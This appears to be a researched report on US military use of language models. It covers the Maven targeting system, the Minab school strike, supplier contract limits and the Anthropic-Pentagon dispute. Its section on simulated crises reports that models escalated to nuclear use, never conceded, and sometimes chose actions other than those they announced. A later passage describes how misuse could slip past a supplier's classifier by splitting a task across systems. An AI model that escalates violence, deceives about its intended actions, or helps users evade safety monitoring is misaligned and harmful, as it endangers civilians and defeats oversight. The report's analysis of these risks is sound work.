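The US military has used frontier models in combat mainly through the Maven Smart System, where they help staff search intelligence, draw up lists of targets and plan strikes. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One of that day's strikes hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Press investigations mainly attribute the school strike to an outdated military record, but they differ on how much the software contributed. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so most public evidence on the models' reliability comes from leaks, exercises and simulated crises.

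### What a language model does inside Maven

Palantir connected Claude to Maven in late 2024. A strike now goes through roughly these steps, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*:

1. Maven gathers satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and documents onto one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
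2. Computer vision programs draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels.
3. An officer asks for a certain kind of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and the system lists them in order of strategic importance.
4. Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons for a chosen target and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
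5. An officer approves the strike or sends the proposal to someone else for further approval.
6. After the strike, the system reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

The language model lets staff put questions to Maven in ordinary English. It also turns intelligence reports into plain language, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's satellite intelligence agency, said language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest what to do next.

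Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that many commentators wrongly took Claude for the main driver of US targeting, when Maven itself was more important. This correction is fair because Maven's sensors, databases and computer vision do not depend on a language model. But a model that helps rank targets influences which ones officers look at first. The Brennan Center cites reports that the military used AI in Iran to assess whether strikes were legal, which requires much more judgment than summarising a report.

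### The war with Iran

The first strikes the military publicly linked to Project Maven were much smaller. In February 2024 US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command said computer vision had helped identify them, according to Airwars, which tracks civilian harm.

CSIS describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The total passed 5,500 by 11 March and 13,000 by 8 April, an average of about 340 a day over the first 38 days. These figures do not show how many targets the software proposed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that planners choose many fixed sites in advance and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* therefore probably exaggerates when it says Claude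 suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command was using Claude in the war for tasks including "target identification", according to The Intercept. The day before the war began, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but CSIS notes that he gave them six months to do so. The military also reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

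The Pentagon has since given xAI's Grok some of the credit. In a June court statement, CDAO head Cameron Stanley said the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the war's first four days was "a testament to the greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). But CSIS wrote in the spring that Anthropic had powered Maven's language features "to date" and that it was unclear which other models would join it.

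Stanley did not explain what Grok had done. It may have been running in part of Maven without public knowledge, or he may have credited it with results that were due more to other software. He had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because the government was asking a judge to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against the power plant that supplies xAI's data centres.

Stanley also said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, which he compared to as many as six million pages of text. No headquarters staff could read that much, so officers must rely on the software to filter what they see.

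### The military's case for speed

Before Maven, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

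Commanders argue that this speed wins battles. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If US forces can quickly assess the damage and strike again, Iran has less time to rebuild. Cooper also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

Critics doubt that people have enough time to make those decisions properly. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although each decision could take longer because many officers can work at once and can review fixed sites long before a war. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and mistakes will follow.

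Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But its evidence is about speed and staff numbers, and doesn't compare how often targeting teams make mistakes with and without the system.

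### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to a UN fact-finding mission. Just Security notes that the school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and that those buildings were a lawful target. The school building had itself once been part of a military base.

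The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Early counts were higher, with the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reporting at least 175 deaths in March and UN News (2026) reporting more than 168. The mission's count is probably the best available, but a separate UN letter in July still cited information that at least 168 people had died.

Press accounts of the cause have changed as more people have talked:

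- In March, officials told The New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible. They blamed human error and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Military maps did not show that the building had become a school.
- The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Targeting staff missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not share data, according to The Decoder.
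- In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets. People involved in the military's review said that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts are compatible. The record was wrong because people had failed to update it, Maven apparently passed the error on, and nobody caught it before the strike. The accounts differ mainly in how large a role they give the software. Semafor's sources point out that the Revolutionary Guard complex would have been a fixed target selected in advance, so planners working without AI might well have relied on the same bad record. Bloomberg's sources suggest that misplaced trust in Maven made the error harder to catch.

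Staff cuts may have mattered as much as the software. The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to job losses and decisions that had reduced their role. Congress had created an office for this work, and Hegseth scaled it back sharply soon after taking office in 2025, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed in the war, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Maven could have worked as programmed in Minab even if Bloomberg's account is right, because working software can still pass on a false record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike. Even if Maven did recommend the school, Claude may not have been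 involved, since software can copy a site from a database to a target list without a language model.

Human error would not legally excuse the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US broke the laws of war by not taking all feasible precautions to protect civilians. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The Pentagon has confirmed that it is investigating the Iran school strike but had published no findings by 26 November. Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school site, yet four months later the administration had not directly accepted blame. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until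 after the midterm elections on 3 November.

### Do people rely too much on the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system that gives fast, confident answers over a slower, more sceptical person. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, fears it could turn an officer's approval of a strike into "a mere formality". What Bloomberg's sources said they saw at Central Command fits this concern, but they did not measure how often it happened.

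In a proper test of Maven, officers would review a set of proposed targets that included deliberate errors. Only half the officers would see Maven's recommendations, and researchers would compare how many errors each group caught. The military has not published such a test.

Analysts who defer to Maven could make more mistakes, judging by older figures on its computer vision. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, and the figures do not cover language models.

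AI did much better on a different task in an Air Force exercise in January 2026. Feffer's *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* reports that the AI system worked more than 100 times faster than people, and that 97% of its plans were tactically viable, compared with 48% of theirs. But a viable plan can still target the wrong building if the information about the target is false, as it was in Minab, where the missiles themselves worked.

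Human approval offers little protection against this kind of error, because an officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated record will find that the two agree. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. AI could also help prevent them, for example by comparing old records with recent satellite images. Lewis said militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that protect civilians, and so do not get them.

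### How models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries for a simulated 14 days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. All the models escalated at first, none reduced tensions over the course of a game, and some turned suddenly to nuclear weapons, according to a summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the US and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the description of the situation affected their choices.

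*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a larger study, found that newer models were no more peaceful. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

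| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one.

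Eight of the 30 actions involved giving ground, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain some of the difference.

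These results are a poor guide to how a model would behave in Maven. Payne's models acted as heads of state in a game with a winner, which may have encouraged aggression, while Maven's models answer questions from staff. The study also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful in the same game. But it gives commanders a reason not to assume that a commercial model will give cautious advice in a crisis. It also suggests the advice could depend on details such as a deadline in the question.

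### What outsiders cannot check

Maven's records would provide the most useful evidence about reliability, but the Pentagon has not published how often the system recommends a wrong target, how long officers spend on each recommendation or how many they reject. Without the rejection rate in particular, outsiders cannot tell whether human approval is a real check. They also cannot tell which model contributed to a given strike, and Amodei's answer about Minab suggests the suppliers may not know either.

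Any findings about Claude may also be out of date, since Maven had switched to rival models by September 2026.

Lewis argues that unless the military studies the effects of its strikes, it cannot know whether AI is making its mistakes more common or less.

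## What limits on use do the contracts contain?

The limits OpenAI has published mostly repeat existing law and Pentagon policy. The exceptions are a March 2026 addition covering data about Americans that the Pentagon buys commercially, and technical controls that OpenAI runs itself. Anthropic wanted to ban mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons regardless of what the law allowed, but the Pentagon refused. The public knows Google's terms only from press reports and knows very little about xAI's.

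### Two ways to limit a buyer

A supplier can ask for a ban on using a model for a named purpose, even a legal one. Or the two sides can agree that the military will follow the law, perhaps naming the laws that matter most. Since the military has to obey those laws anyway, such a promise adds little unless it specifies what the laws mean or gives the supplier a way to enforce them.

The choice also affects who interprets the limit. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its own bans, while OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that this is the main difference between the two companies' approaches. During an operation, often only the government interprets the limits, and a supplier that disagrees can usually complain only afterwards.

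A supplier's leverage also depends on the type of purchase, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Under an "other transaction" agreement, each side has only the rights it negotiated. If a model reaches the military inside Palantir's software, some of the limits on its use may be in the developer's contract with Palantir, which the government did not sign.

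### Did the Pentagon adopt "any lawful use"?

In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered that every contract for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, or by 8 July. Tillipman thinks the order also covers technical safeguards, since a model that refuses a lawful request limits a lawful use.

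The standard soon appeared in the main deals. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Google and xAI accepted it early and removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI's February agreement allows "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon described the eight agreements of May 2026 as allowing "lawful operational use".

It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon changed its other contracts. Two days before the deadline, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth that he had given Congress no details of the May agreements beyond that phrase. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical (Warren, 2026). The Pentagon signs hundreds of AI contracts a year, so a few well-known deals are weak evidence about the rest.

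The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause, but in October it issued contract templates for another of Hegseth's concerns, the political neutrality of AI models. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that require suppliers to document how their models meet Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles. These templates set conditions on the supplier's product but do not restrict how the military uses it.

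GSA tried something similar for civilian agencies. Its first draft would have stopped AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. By June it had pulled back from demanding a broad licence for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA has since finalised the wording, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* by the law firm Wiley.

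### OpenAI's terms on autonomous weapons

OpenAI published extracts from its classified-network agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after signing it, and added two surveillance clauses on 2 March. The contract language is narrower than the three "red lines" OpenAI says it has: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

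The weapons clause bars the military from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already "requires human control". No US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren points out, so the main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

That directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Judgment is also a looser requirement than control. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. If the Pentagon reads the directive that way, OpenAI's ban may cover very little.

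The agreement also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing before deployment, which the Pentagon had already imposed on itself. Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions applies only where existing rules require a person's approval.

OpenAI argues that the contract adds protection by fixing the rules as they stood at signing, so that if the Pentagon later loosened the directive, the older version would still govern OpenAI's models. This could matter soon, because in June Trump signed a new policy on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects it to lead to an update of the autonomous weapons policy that could radically change the US approach.

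The published text only partly supports OpenAI's reading. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that this means whatever its policy is at the time. Tillipman notes that outsiders would need the full agreement to judge how the freeze works.

### OpenAI's terms on surveillance

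The February text lists the authorities that the Pentagon must follow when it handles private information for intelligence:

- the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches
- the National Security Act of 1947, which set up the modern intelligence system
- the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs electronic spying inside the US
- Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work
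- Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose

All of these rules would bind the Pentagon even without its agreement with OpenAI. The agreement also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". Monitoring that follows the listed rules is arguably constrained, so this clause may add nothing to them. Another sentence bars use of the model for domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it, which also adds nothing to existing law.

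Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic, and a user boycott helped to make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March he announced the new clauses.

The first new clause bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon agrees that this ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the clearest case of OpenAI's contract language going beyond the law, because the government can legally buy much of that information.

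But the wording is ambiguous. The ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws", a phrase that could merely reinforce the ban or could limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the rest of the agreement supports the second, weaker reading. She also worries about the word "intentionally", because the agreement as published does not define domestic surveillance. Analysts who collect information on Americans as a by-product of another task could say they never intended to.

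OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But an analysis in Tech Policy Press infers from the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" that officials think such surveillance is sometimes legal. Both could be right if the Pentagon does not count analysing purchased data as "surveillance".

The promise to exclude intelligence agencies such as the NSA is even less certain. OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" it, but it does not appear in the two clauses the company quoted. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep the tools from analysts working on the war with Iran. OpenAI said serving those agencies would require a new agreement, while Altman described a "follow-on modification", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance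 protections to AI deal* (2026). A modification could be much quicker and less visible than a new agreement.

The two sides had reportedly not signed the revised text by 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

### Technical safeguards and cleared staff

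OpenAI's other protections do not depend on how the Pentagon reads the law. The company runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its "safety stack" and can update classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests. It says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. The law does not require these measures, and a classifier can stop a request before any harm occurs. Tillipman calls the safety stack potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal.

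Cloud-only deployment rules out installing the model on a drone that has to work without a connection, but the military could still use a cloud model to choose a target and send the result to a weapon. OpenAI is therefore too confident when it argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the device itself. That may be true of a weapon that has lost its data link, but many weapons keep one.

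The safety stack may also conflict with the Pentagon's right to use the models for "all lawful purposes". If the stack blocks a lawful request, the published terms do not settle whether that right or OpenAI's control of its safeguards comes first. Altman told staff he hoped that good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which relies on the models' commercial appeal more than on a contractual right. The Pentagon had already asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI denies agreeing to that wording.

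OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop", but the published terms do not give them a veto or require their approval for each use. Altman told employees at a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

OpenAI says it could end the contract as a last resort if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the misuse would already have happened. Other transaction agreements like this one fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which normally gives federal contractors a way to pursue claims, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. Leaving could also be difficult, because Trump's June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling systems already in use without government approval, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The memorandum also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds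 with administration policy, which could discourage suppliers from objecting.

### How the companies' terms compare

| Company | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | Ban on mass surveillance | Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic would enforce its bans |
| OpenAI (published extracts) | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | OpenAI says it keeps full control |
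| Google (press reports) | Not intended for mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Same condition, which also covers target selection | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
| xAI (press reports) | "All lawful use" | "All lawful use" | xAI removed some restrictions |

Anthropic's bans would have prohibited things that the law allows, but they were narrow. They left the military free to spy on foreigners and to use Claude in targeting as long as people made the decisions, as it did in Iran. Semafor reports that Anthropic's leaders also worried that the military would use models for tasks they couldn't do reliably.

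Anthropic says that its Pentagon contracts never included either use. According to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's original agreement had no "all lawful use" clause, and such explicit wording is unusual in defence contracts. The Pentagon asked for the clause later. Mowshowitz says outsiders cannot tell how many of the original protections were in the contract and how many came from the working relationship. This makes it hard to check OpenAI's claim that its deal has more guardrails than Anthropic's did.

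Google's limit is broader than the others in that it mentions target selection, but it is weak in every other respect. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* cites The Information's report that the system "should not be used" for the listed purposes, which is softer than "shall not". The condition about human oversight seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so mass surveillance with a person in charge might be allowed. The same document denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal (Fortune, 2026), but unlike in 2018, the company went ahead.

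### An example: location data from a broker

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. The Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, according to Warren. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of a person's past movements. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not cover data that anyone can buy.

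Suppose a military office buys a year of location records for a US city, and an analyst wants to use a model to work out who attended a series of protests, where they live and whom they met.

A contract that allows "any lawful use" and sets no other limits requires only that an analysis be legal. If the Pentagon's lawyers approve the analysis, the supplier has no contractual ground to object.

OpenAI's February terms give nearly the same result. The lawyers would have to find a defined foreign intelligence purpose, which is difficult for a list of protesters but much easier if the office says it is looking for foreign agents among them. The March clauses should stop the project if it only lists protesters, because the analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. It is less clear whether they would stop a search for foreign agents, because officials could describe the agents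 as the target and everyone else's movements as incidental.

Anthropic's ban would probably block both versions, since the analysis covers a whole city and the ban would apply even if the analysis were legal. But a ban needs careful definitions as much as a reference to the law does. If the analyst looked up a single American in the same data, that might not count as "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's March wording, which covers any deliberate tracking of "U.S. persons or nationals", seems to protect that person better.

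To enforce its limits, either company would also have to detect prohibited use. A classifier might flag a request to identify protesters, but the misuse would be harder to detect if an analyst asked for a program to group coordinates by device number, then ran it on another system.

### Who should set the limits?

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the talks with Anthropic, argued that one private company could not be allowed to control the military's rules and policies. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can vote out a company's board. A commander also needs to know that a tool will not stop working during an operation because its supplier disapproves. If every supplier set its own rules, the limits on US forces would depend on which model a unit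 used. Company rules are not especially durable either. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024 and Google dropped its weapons pledge a year later, without a public vote on either.

Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

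The argument for the companies' limits is that requiring only legal compliance is a weaker safeguard when the law is out of date. Congress has never decided whether a machine may choose whom to kill. The rules on purchased data date from a time when the government needed many analysts to interpret the movements of people across a city, and that expense limited surveillance that the law allowed. A model removes much of the expense. Developers also know better than most buyers where their models fail, and any company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

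Michael's argument is strong on control of operations but weaker where Congress has made no rule, because "any lawful use" then leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the model. The Council on Foreign Relations separates the question of who controls a system from what the government may lawfully do with it. The Pentagon could insist on tools that no supplier can switch off and still accept tighter limits on their use. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

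Tillipman concludes that neither side's contract is a good place for these decisions, because contracts bind only those who sign them and the parties can change them in private. She wants Congress and the courts to decide. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* is more favourable to contracts, because a government can use them to turn legal limits into technical requirements before a supplier builds the system, though this works only if the government wants the limits.

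In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence policy bill that would put Directive 3000.09's standard for autonomous weapons into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it alone. The bill would require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, along with records of how it selected targets. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee otherwise largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival proposals from Democratic senators.

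## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth used two separate laws to designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California found the government had illegally punished the company for its speech, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from defence work, though civilian agencies may buy its products.

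### The talks and the ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It shows that Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited the two uses at issue, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the $200 million agreement of July 2025.

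In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. His argument was partly technical, as Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

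Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department did object to a supplier setting the limits.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel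 companies to accept orders for national defence.

These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to it. According to the legal news site Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act by 27 February, in favour of the designation. The courts therefore never had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to remove limits on its model.

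### The announcements of 27 February

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

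A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations. He declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from hosting Claude for anyone. The government later conceded that no law authorised this part of the order.

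Other agencies acted within days. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders.

The Pentagon prepared its formal justification afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo that described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and said Anthropic might alter or disable it during a war. He also claimed that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said this referred to a meeting on 4 December where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans.

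Michael's last complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here". The next day the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with other defence suppliers.

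### The two laws

Hegseth made separate designations under two laws. Both let him exclude a technology supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently, and challenges under each go to a different court. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains the newer law, and the California order explains the older one.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
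|---|---|---|
| Origin | A measure from 2010 to protect military networks from attack | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how the product is designed or works |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
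| Other main steps | Consult procurement officials and tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent security need can delay |
| Court | A federal district court, in this case in California | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| What it bars | Supplying Pentagon national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Pentagon contracts, and subcontracts for Pentagon work |

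Neither law appears to let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. Trump's order to civilian agencies was not based on either designation.

### The first rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party until the court decides the case. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the older law. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. To grant the injunction, Lin had to find that Anthropic had a strong case and would suffer serious harm otherwise. Her 43-page ruling criticised the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. She gave her full reasons in August.

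On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In a four-page order, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was legal, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Until they ruled, Anthropic could not take on new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

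### The August ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against speech that the First Amendment protects. To prove retaliation, a company must show that:

- its speech was protected
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking
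- the speech was a substantial reason for the response

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

Lin found much of her evidence in the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk increased as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also thought the government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Michael was still trying to agree a contract the day after the designation, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

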